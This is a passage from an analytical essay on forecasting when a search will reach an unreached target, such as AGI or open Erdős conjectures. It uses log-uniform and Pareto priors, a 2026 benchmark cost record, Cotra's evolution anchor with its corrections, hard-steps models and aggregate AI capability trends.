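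He got higher central estimates when he counted researcher-years (8%) or growth in computing power (15%). When he combined the three approaches and gave an initial 10% weight to AGI being impossible, he got 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. These figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a forecast of AGI today, because the method deliberately ignores how capable AI systems have become.

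The same formula applies to a single search. A forecaster who expected a median of about 100,000 iterations and has seen 1,000 failures gives the next 1,000 iterations a 1% chance of reaching the target, compared with 50% under Laplace's rule.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Choosing *N* is hard when the forecaster doesn't know whether a target needs a thousand iterations or a billion. Cotton-Barratt proposed a prior for this situation in his 2014 essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty *D* and work on it succeeds once the total effort reaches *D*. He counts the difficulty as unknown if the forecaster thinks no tenfold range has more than about a 30% chance of containing *D*.

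The simplest prior that fits is log-uniform, which gives every tenfold range between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y* the same probability. The chance of success by effort *z* is then

log(*z*/*x*)/log(*y*/*x*).

If the work has failed through *z*, the forecaster removes everything below *z* and rescales the rest. The chance of success before the effort reaches a larger amount *w* becomes

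log(*w*/*z*)/log(*y*/*z*).

Suppose the effort needed for success has a log-uniform prior from 1 to 10^9 units (iterations or dollars, for example), and the first 10^3 units have brought no success. Six tenfold ranges remain, each equally likely to contain the point of success. Doubling the effort covers 0.301 of a tenfold range, so the chance of success before the effort doubles is 0.301/6, or 5%. The chance of success before it grows tenfold is 1/6, or 17%.

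The target may also be unreachable. If the forecaster gave that a 30% chance at the start, the failures raise it to 39%, because they eliminate a third of the reachable cases and none of the unreachable ones. The chance of success before a tenfold increase drops from 17% to 10%.

The upper limit is usually a guess, and the forecast depends heavily on it. In every row of this table, the first 10^3 units have failed.

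| Upper limit | Success before effort doubles | Success before effort grows tenfold | Tenfold, with a 30% prior that the target is unreachable | Median total effort, if reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 30% | 100% | 37% | 3,200 |
| 10^6 | 10% | 33% | 18% | 32,000 |
| 10^9 | 5% | 17% | 10% | 1 million |
| 10^12 | 3% | 11% | 7% | 32 million |
| 10^18 | 2% | 7% | 4% | 32 billion |

Raising the upper limit from 10^6 to 10^18 changes the chance of success before a tenfold budget increase by a factor of five, but it changes the median by a factor of a million. A forecaster in this position can therefore say something useful about whether the next budget increase will reach the target, but hardly anything about when the search will succeed. The lower limit matters much less. It has no effect if the target is certainly reachable, and raising it from 1 to 100 changes the 10% only to 11%.

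Treating *D* as fixed ignores luck, which makes two runs of the same search need different numbers of iterations. Accounting for luck changes the forecast little here. If the unknown is instead a constant success rate, spread log-uniformly between 1 in a billion and 1, then after 1,000 failures the chance of success is 5.2% if the total number of iterations doubles and 17.4% if it grows tenfold.

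Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. After *z* units of failure, the next unit succeeds with probability about *α*/*z*, where *α* controls how thick the tail is. At *α* = 1, a doubling of effort has a 50% chance of success, as with Laplace's rule. The log-uniform prior up to 10^9 corresponds to an *α* of only about 0.07 at this point. So the two methods can give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten, even though both are meant to express ignorance.

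The log-uniform prior is wrong when we know something about the problem that limits *D*. If every solution includes 1,000 units of routine work, *D* can't be less than 1,000. If a slow method would certainly succeed within 100,000 units, then 100,000 is a firm upper limit, and much of the probability may belong close to it. The 20-bit password has such a limit because a search can try every string.

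### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides a small record of how often extra effort has succeeded on targets that nobody had reached. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. An AI agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The targets are theorems rather than AI capabilities, so the success rates don't carry over to a search for, say, a better coding agent.

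In the main run, five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. If each attempt is counted only up to $300, the Astra run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per resolution.

The actual cost was probably about $37,000. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the agent's budget meter used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had therefore spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards by not counting a third conjecture, which Astra had disproved for $405. The score of two therefore depends on the budget limit they chose.

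They also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures for over $220,000.

| Conjecture | Attempts that resolved it | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. By the rule of three, the average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1.7%. But each conjecture had only about three attempts, and three failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 63% on that conjecture. The pooled record is therefore very weak evidence about any particular conjecture.

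We can also test a prior against the record. A log-uniform prior from $1 to $1 billion would have predicted about 19 resolutions among the 68 problems at $300 each, but there were only two. Total spending was $220,000, an average of about $3,200 per problem, or roughly 11 times the original limit. The same prior would have predicted about ten more resolutions from that increase, but there were three. The prior was too optimistic for this set, partly because Bloom chose problems that many mathematicians had already failed to solve. It would fit the later results if this model could not resolve about 70% of the remaining conjectures at any budget up to $1 billion, although other priors would fit just as well. The comparison is rough because the money paid for separate attempts of different sizes rather than one long attempt at each problem.

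These odds soon went out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. At the September rate of about three further solutions per tenfold increase in spending, 12 more would have taken a budget 10,000 times as large. The page doesn't give failed attempts or costs for these outside solutions, so nobody can use it to extend the spending record. But it shows that a forecast for one model at rising budgets can be a poor guide to when anyone will reach the target.

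A failure in this record doesn't always mean that the model found no argument, because it could have run out of money while formalising one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points in the plane took 18 pages, but its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A conjecture might also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's basic assumptions, which would make that target unreachable.

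### Objections to forecasts from ignorance

One objection is that the priors are invented. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution, and whether any set of solved problems supports it. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating the shape of the tail from a broad class of solved problems. But that class omits open problems, so it would make difficult targets look rarer than they are. The record of the 68 conjectures is better for this purpose because it includes the failures.

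Every forecast of the waiting time depends on a prior, even if the forecaster doesn't state one. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that Laplace's uniform prior gives success rates below 1 in 10,000 no more probability than an equally narrow range around 35%. Many processes rarely succeed, so this seemingly neutral prior is a strong and doubtful assumption. Forecasters can address this by publishing the forecast under several priors. If an operator would make the same decision with upper limits of 10^6 and 10^12, the choice of prior hardly matters. Otherwise, the operator should know that the decision depends on a guess.

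The trials are also rarely independent. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that technology improves, so later attempts at AGI should have better chances than earlier ones. Within a single search, later attempts can have worse chances because runs get stuck, so a forecaster should count whole runs. After a major change to the model or the evaluator, the forecaster should restart the count and treat the old failures as weaker evidence.

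Davidson tested how much the assumption matters using models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. The yearly chance of AGI in these models starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades it was within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model, because he assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained. He tried only a few types of sequential model, so the result is limited reassurance. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* makes the more basic objection that AGI research had no clear first trial, so there is no sensible probability to assign to one. This is a fair point about the interpretation, but a forecaster can avoid it by choosing a median difficulty directly and calculating *N* from that.

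The choice of reference class, the group of past cases from which the forecaster takes the prior, is easier to abuse. A forecaster who already has a date in mind can usually find a class that supports it. Davidson acknowledges that he chose his four classes because he could extract usable numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant to AGI, and he thinks others could reasonably differ by at least a factor of three. One class rests on 11 scientific and technological achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 are successes, and so is biological evolution, which some forecasters use as a reference case for human-level AI.

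Fixing the class before seeing the results prevents part of the problem. Bloom chose his conjectures subjectively, but he did so before the benchmark run, and the result includes all of them. Announced successes are selected after the results are known. In August 2026, OpenAI reported ten mathematical proofs that cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on his blog that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it spent that much on each of ten failures for every success, the cost per success would be up to $22,000.

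### Milestones and partial scores

A forecaster can learn more than a count of failures shows if some runs have come part of the way. Suppose every successful run must pass a certain milestone. Then

P(target) = P(milestone) × P(target, given the milestone).

Say 50 of 1,000 runs reach the milestone and none reach the target. The estimate for the first factor is 5%, and the 50 failures put an upper bound of 5.8% on the second. Multiplying them gives 0.29%, almost the same bound as the 1,000 failures gave without the milestone, so recording the milestone does not by itself improve the bound.

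The operator can use the milestone as a new starting point by saving the 50 runs when they reach it and launching 20 copies of each with fresh random draws. If all 1,000 copies fail, the chance of reaching the target from the milestone is probably below 0.3%, and the chance for a complete run is below about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700. Establishing that from the original starting point would have taken about 20,000 complete runs. If 20 copies succeed instead, the estimated chance is 2% from the milestone and 0.1% overall. The copies should come from many different runs, since copies of one run may share a dead end. The true bounds are also somewhat looser than these, because 50 runs give only a rough estimate of the chance of reaching the milestone.

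Partial scores also help rule out early success, which the priors above cannot do. Cotton-Barratt notes that nobody expects another $100 to produce a fusion reactor today, whatever a formula based on past spending implies. Davidson similarly admits that his near-term estimates for AGI were too high because his method didn't account for how far AI systems then were from the goal. If a search for a faster program needs a tenfold improvement, and its best run has gained 5% in 1,000 iterations, a forecaster can reasonably lower the estimated chance of success in the next hundred. An evaluator that gives no partial credit, like the one in the palindrome problem, provides no such evidence.

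Milestones are misleading when the last step is much harder than the others. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may account for nearly all of its difficulty, so solving the other parts hardly helps. For example, on the 100-bit jump function with a gap of 3, a run at the edge of the gap looks 97% complete but has done less than 0.1% of the expected work. Forecasters who think nobody can judge the share of the work completed can use Davidson's framework, which doesn't require that estimate.

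A milestone may also not be on the way to the target. For example, some of Lenski's bacteria became fitter while moving further from using citrate. The restart calculation fails if runs can reach the target without passing the milestone, because it leaves out the runs that do so.

Slow progress led to the opposite error for some Erdős conjectures, making them look further from resolution than they were. Conjecture 126 concerns how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* numbers. Erdős and Pál Turán proved in 1934 that this number grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked several times for any improvement on that rate. By this measure, there had been no progress for about 90 years. Astra then proved a far stronger bound, proportional to the square root of *n*, and resolved the conjecture in all four attempts for less than $250 each. By contrast,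 mathematicians had been proving special cases of Conjecture 548, about which trees a graph must contain, since 1962. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Astra's proof of the full conjecture as surprisingly short, but only one of three attempts found it.

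## Using biological evolution to estimate the search needed for human-level AI

When no run has reached a target, forecasters can sometimes use evidence from a different search that succeeded. For human-level AI, they usually use biological evolution, which varied organisms by mutation, selected them by survival and reproduction, and eventually produced human intelligence. Failed runs alone cannot set an upper limit on the difficulty of reaching human-level AI, but an estimate of how much work evolution took might.

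### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight.
2. Researchers can estimate how much computation that search used.
3. Engineers could repeat the search, or do something equivalent, with no more computation.
4. Human-level AI therefore needs at most that much computation.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses earlier forms of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, and distinguishes two versions. In the literal version, engineers run an evolutionary algorithm on computers fast enough to match natural selection. In the looser version, evolution's success shows only that workable designs for intelligence are not too hard to find, so engineers should find one by another method. The looser version needs no estimate of computation,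 but it needs a separate reason to believe that engineers can find such a design, and a strong enough reason would make the evidence from evolution unnecessary.

Both versions also assume that evolution's success on Earth was not a fluke.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which made the report public as a draft. Cotra forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She took several estimates of the necessary computation from biology and called them anchors. For the evolution anchor she multiplied three rough numbers, which Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes:

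- about 10^16 seconds since the first nervous systems;
- about 10^21 animals alive at any moment, most of them comparable to nematodes, which are tiny worms;
- about 10^4 arithmetic operations per second in each animal's nervous system.

The product is 10^41 operations. Humans hardly affect it, because seven billion brains at 10^15 operations per second total 7 × 10^24 operations per second, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and humans were absent for nearly all of the period.

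In a search of this kind, each animal is one scored candidate. If a nematode lives for about 10^6 seconds, or 12 days, evolution went through roughly 10^31 candidates, with 10^10 operations for each. AlphaEvolve uses thousands of proposals, each requiring far more computation to produce. The anchor covers only total computation, so it doesn't matter whether engineers use many candidates that need little computation or a few that need a lot.

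Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% in her forecast. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that this anchor alone implied a 50% chance of affordable transformative AI by about 2090, while the weighted average of all the anchors implied about 2052. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. The main error was in a different part of the model, which greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

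### Costs that the anchor leaves out

Rerunning evolution requires simulating animals' surroundings as well as their neurons, because the neurons respond to those surroundings. Sempere compares this with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose training required simulating the board as well as the network. He doesn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. It could range from something like the computer game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere, which could need far more computing power than any current supercomputer has.

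Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects the proposed corrections. In its table, adding Sempere's simpler worlds leaves the anchor at 10^41 operations, because running Minecraft for 10^16 seconds takes only 5 × 10^27. But that figure is for one world shared by all the animals, so each of 10^21 worms would get about one operation every 60 years. If the environment took 10^4 operations per second for each animal, it would require as much computation as the neurons. If it took a thousand times that, the total would rise to 10^44.

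A smaller population in a simpler world would take less computation to simulate, but Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the estimate would no longer be based on what evolution did. They spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and made little progress.

Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so there is no obvious reason to count neural activity but ignore the heart or the weather. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* therefore counts every atom in living things and their surroundings, at one operation per atom per second. It gives a total of 10^70 operations, but its own factors of 10^44 atoms and 10^16 seconds multiply to 10^60.

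Shulman and Bostrom answer this kind of objection by noting that evolution already had a realistic world and didn't need to simulate one, and that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to copy nature closely. Tests of abstract reasoning might select for intelligence with much less computation. This is a good reply to the idea that we would have to simulate every atom, but it replaces evolution's evaluator with one that people design. An evaluator that takes little computation to run can reward the wrong thing, as the exploits in the transaction-scheduling task showed.

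Another approach estimates computation from the energy in the sunlight that Earth receives. Ege Erdil, a forecaster, calculated that this energy could power 10^45 operations at the theoretical limit of efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt got 6 × 10^40 using the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 using that of the human body. These lower figures are hard to reproduce. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, that sunlight could power about 10^47 operations over 10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt must have counted much less energy, or much less computation per joule, so their figures are a weak reason to lower the anchor.

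### What evolution wasted

Engineers could also search more efficiently than evolution, which did not select specifically for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste. Larger brains use more energy and delay maturity, so selection often works against them. Much selection acted on other traits, such as defences against parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept occurring. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom find no basis for saying whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A saving of 25 would reduce the anchor to 10^16 operations. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 operations and did not produce human-level AI, so known methods clearly don't save that much.

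Evolution's waste makes the anchor too high, but it still works as an upper limit. That limit would be too low only if the anchor omitted computation that the search needs. In a review of the report, Jennifer Lin argues that engineers would also have to search over architectures (the basic designs of the network and its learning rules), which the anchor may leave out.

The anchor covers the slightly different brain design that each animal tried out, but it leaves out the earlier evolution of the genomes that produced those designs. Genomes had by then been evolving for billions of years and may have become good at producing useful variation. If engineers choose a way of encoding designs in which nearly every change is harmful, 10^41 operations may not be enough. In the broad-peak model, a small difference in how often changes help can alter the search time exponentially. Lin doesn't estimate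 how much this would add to the search, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

| Change to the anchor | Total operations |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| Add one simple game world | 10^41 |
| Use sunlight, at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10^45 |
| Use sunlight, at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 |
| Simulate every atom | 10^60 |
| Allow for luck on Earth (Erdil) | up to 10^47 |
| Add a search over architectures | higher, by an unknown amount |
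| Remove evolution's waste | lower, by an unknown amount |

How much these corrections matter depends on what is being forecast. With a log-uniform prior that runs from 10^24 operations (about what Google's PaLM model used in 2022) to the anchor, the next tenfold increase in computation has a 6% chance of being enough if the anchor is 10^41, and a 3% chance if it is 10^60. The same change in the anchor raises the median much more, from about 3 × 10^32 operations to 10^42.

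### Inferring difficulty from one success

Everything so far assumes that evolution would succeed again if repeated. Earth provides one success, which is normally weak but useful evidence. If a search with a constant chance of success finishes after time *t*, the 95% confidence interval for its mean time runs from about 0.27*t* to 40*t*. The anchor would then be too low by a factor of 40 at most, which is small compared with the other corrections.

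That interval applies only if the observer would also have seen a failure, and nobody could have observed evolution failing to produce observers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this observation selection effect by comparing a case where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

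The effect removes the upper end of the interval. If only one planet in a million succeeds, engineers who repeat evolution should expect to simulate a million planets, which would take 10^47 operations. That matches the largest correction for luck in the table. If one in 10^1000 succeeds, they should expect to need 10^1041 operations, and the anchor is useless as a limit.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

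Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with an example. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. The question is what they should believe about how the coin landed.

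Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of some chosen group of observers, called a reference class. Before seeing their room number, they consider heads and tails equally likely. If they then find that they are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails.

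The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. On waking, they therefore consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. If they then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, the odds return to even.

In the evolutionary case, hard evolution corresponds to heads and easy evolution to tails. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, both hypotheses predict that every observer lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so the odds don't change. Under self-indication, the odds shift toward easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, because it produces that many times as many observers like us, and evidence favoring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

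Forecasters have reason to be cautious about that number, because the same rule makes it certain, to anyone who gives the hypothesis any nonzero prior probability, that infinitely many observers like us exist. The rule also doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few civilisations would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion. So even a forecaster who accepts self-indication has to allow for intelligence being some orders of magnitude harder to evolve than a rate of one success per solar system would imply.

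### Intelligence in other animals

Forecasters who reject the self-indication assumption need evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom find such evidence in convergent evolution, where separate lineages independently develop the same ability. Observers will always find that their own lineage evolved intelligence, but not necessarily that any other did.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Elephants are another example of intelligence that evolved separately from ours.

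Suppose an ability that observers don't need in order to exist evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. Finding the ability on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. In *The Cosmic Zoo*, Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) apply similar reasoning to life in general. They note that image-forming vision evolved at least ten times, and conclude that most major innovations after the origin of life were likely.

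The octopus evidence leaves three gaps in the case for the evolution anchor. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a worm that already had neurons, and evolving these or some less visible feature of the worm might have taken extraordinary luck. Octopus and crow brains might also work in ways that don't scale up, much as a strong chess program does not extend to other tasks. Finally, no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so the step from animal to human intelligence could be the hard part. This is weak evidence, though, because humans occupy that niche and may have kept other species out.

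Convergent evolution is therefore evidence that getting from the first simple nervous systems to the brains of crows did not require extreme luck. That span covers most of the period in the evolution anchor.

### Hard steps

The timing of evolution also provides evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time intelligence typically takes to evolve with the time a planet stays habitable. If intelligence typically took much less time, he argued, we should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. The two times would be about equal only by coincidence, because he saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the life of the Sun. He concluded that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than the time available, and that Earth was one of the rare planets where it appeared in time.

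Carter attributed the long typical time to hard steps, which his later *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as essential steps that are unlikely to occur in the time available.

Suppose two steps must happen in order, with constant chances *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ per unit of time, and that the habitable window lasts one unit. The probability density for finishing them at times *t*₁ and *t*₂ is

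*λ*₁ *e*^(−*λ*₁*t*₁) × *λ*₂ *e*^(−*λ*₂(*t*₂ − *t*₁)).

If both steps normally take much longer than the window, the exponents are close to zero and the density is close to *λ*₁*λ*₂ for every pair of times in the window. About *λ*₁*λ*₂/2 of the planets then succeed. Among those planets, every pair of times is about equally likely, whatever the rates. The steps are therefore timed like two moments picked at random and put in order, so on average they happen one third and two thirds of the way through the window.

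The table shows the exact values when both steps are equally hard. Times are in windows.

| Expected time of each step | Planets that finish both | Average time of the first step | Average time of the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1 in 214 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Between the last two rows, success becomes more than 9,000 times rarer, but the average times change by less than 1% of the window. The same holds if one step would take 10 windows on average and the other 1,000, so the dates don't show which step was harder. Hanson (1998) concludes in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that life's early appearance on Earth does not show that its origin was easy.

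Timing limits the number of hard steps. On average, *n* hard steps divide the window into *n* + 1 equal gaps, including the time left after the last step. About 4.4 billion years of Earth's window of perhaps 5.5 billion have passed, or 80%, which is when the last of four steps would finish on average. The chance that *n* hard steps all finish in the first 80% is 0.8^*n*, which is 41% for four steps, 21% for seven, about 5% for 13 and about 1 in 5 billion for 100. A history with hundreds of hard steps is very unlikely, but a dozen is possible.

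This calculation assumes that steps are permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that can undo steps. Shulman and Bostrom note that if catastrophes often undid steps, Carter's model would underestimate the number of hard steps.

The timing of the hard steps matters more to the evolution anchor than their number. Engineers don't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells, so luck in those steps doesn't affect a count that begins with the first neurons. Using the timing model, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. But even one would be enough to make the anchor's upper limit too low. If that step normally took 1,000 times as long as the available window, the dates would look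 the same, and repeating evolution would take at least 1,000 times as much compute as that limit.

### A history without hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) questions whether there were any hard steps. It examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. People consider each one improbable mainly because it seems to have happened only once.

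Bains and Schulze-Makuch offer two other explanations. One is that evidence of repeated origins may have disappeared. For example, plants and algae got their photosynthetic structures when an ancestor absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out much earlier, nobody would have noticed. The other explanation, which they call "pulling up the ladder", is that the first success may have prevented others by taking the available resources or changing the environment.

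Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to changes in the environment. Humans need more than half of today's oxygen level to live on Earth long-term, and the planet reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago. On this account, humans could not have lived on Earth for roughly the first 91% of its history, so their absence during that time doesn't suggest that they were unlikely to evolve. Carter had found it hard to think of a reason for such a delay.

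Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, replies that this does not explain why the major steps are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, or why the typical gap between them is about as long as the habitable time that remains. He thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps.

The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because hard steps are evenly spaced only when averaged over many planets. On a single planet, they are spaced like random points, which tend to cluster. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the shortest of the four gaps between them would average about 0.2 billion years and the longest about 1.9 billion. By the dates Mills and colleagues use, Earth's shortest gap was 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and its longest was 1.1 to 1.4 billion. The chance that all four gaps would be at least 0.5 billion years long is only about 10%, so Earth's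 history is, if anything, more regular than the model predicts.

Hanson's point about the remaining time is harder to answer, because nothing in the oxygen account obviously links the pace of oxygenation to the life of the Sun. Mills and colleagues suggest that other planets may have changed faster than Earth did, but nobody knows how typical Earth is. They present their account as a testable alternative to hard steps and do not claim to have disproved them.

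If they are right, the anchor needs little or no correction for luck. It may even be slightly too high, because it includes animals that lived when there was too little oxygen for humans. But that period covers only about a third of the 600 million years that Cotra estimates have passed since the first nervous systems, so excluding it would make a negligible difference on this scale.

### Yudkowsky's objection

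Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. Astral Codex Ten reports that he distrusted the anchors and expected new kinds of AI to make the calculations irrelevant. The amount of computation a task needs depends on the method. The estimate of 10^41 operations is for one method, blind mutation and selection among animals, and the next method engineers invent could need almost any smaller amount. Cotra allowed for better methods by halving the requirement every two to three years. But a steady rate of improvement would miss an invention that makes possible what no amount of money could achieve before. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, for example, but people could by 1920.

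Yudkowsky also argued that AI would probably arrive earlier than Cotra forecast. Existing methods might work quickly, and if they would instead take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find one.

One reply to Yudkowsky's objection is that the anchors are meant to set limits. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes the method as bounding the date of transformative AI rather than pinpointing it. A new method can only mean that AI needs less compute than the limit, so the objection doesn't refute the limit. This defends the argument from evolution well, but not the way the forecast used it. Cotra's hypothesis was that engineers would be about as efficient as natural selection, and its 10% weight pulled the average towards later dates. An upper limit shouldn't do that, because it only rules out higher values.

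The other reply is based on the record since 2020. Astral Codex Ten argues that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by 2026, and that computation remained a good guide to progress. Cotra's model expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. With measured growth rates, a later version of the model gives a date of about 2030. So the method did better than Yudkowsky predicted, although he was right that its dates were too late.

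That record doesn't support the evolution anchor in particular. Astral Codex Ten finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the estimate based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days would have given almost the same forecast.

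## Why overall AI progress can be smoother than any single search

Broad measures of AI capability have risen along fairly regular curves for years, even though individual searches stall, jump and reach different levels from the same starting point. A forecaster who knew nothing about search and extended those curves would often have been roughly right, which is a serious objection to pessimism about forecasting. The curves are probably regular because each one combines the results of a great many searches.

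### Two broad measures

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, choosing the values for which

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

best matches the real scores. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

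METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures how long a task a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave 170 tasks to leading models and timed skilled people on most of them. For each model they fitted

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

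Some of this regularity comes from combining many tests into one measure. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that someone looking at benchmark scores in 2013 might have predicted progress in speech recognition two years ahead, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. A combined measure hides such surprises because a jump on one test moves the total only a little.

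The trends can also change slope. Epoch found that its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. A forecaster who extended the old rate from April 2024 to September 2026 would have expected a gain of about 19 points, while the new rate gives about 36. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. By that rule, the forecaster would have underestimated task length tenfold. The trends are regular enough to be useful, but one change of slope can cause a larger error than all the noise around the trend line.

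### How irregular searches add up

Suppose that *n* independent searches each add an amount to a capability index in a year, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Their total has mean *nμ* and standard deviation *σ*√*n*, so its relative spread is

(*σ*/*μ*)/√*n*.

With a hundred times as many searches, the total therefore varies only a tenth as much relative to its size. In this table, each search has a 10% chance of success in a year, and the gain per success is set so that the expected total is always 15 points.

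| Searches | Gain from each success | Standard deviation of the yearly total | Chance of no gain all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 points | 11.6 points | 21% |
| 150 | 1 point | 3.7 points | 1 in 7 million |
| 1,500 | 0.1 points | 1.2 points | practically none |

In the last row, 90% of the searches fail and nobody can predict which will succeed, yet the total usually stays within about two points of 15. AI companies run many projects at once on training data, architectures, training methods and the software around a model. They can also move staff and computing power away from stalled projects, which makes the total steadier still. Nobody outside the companies knows how many separate gains go into a new model, so we can only guess which row of the table applies.

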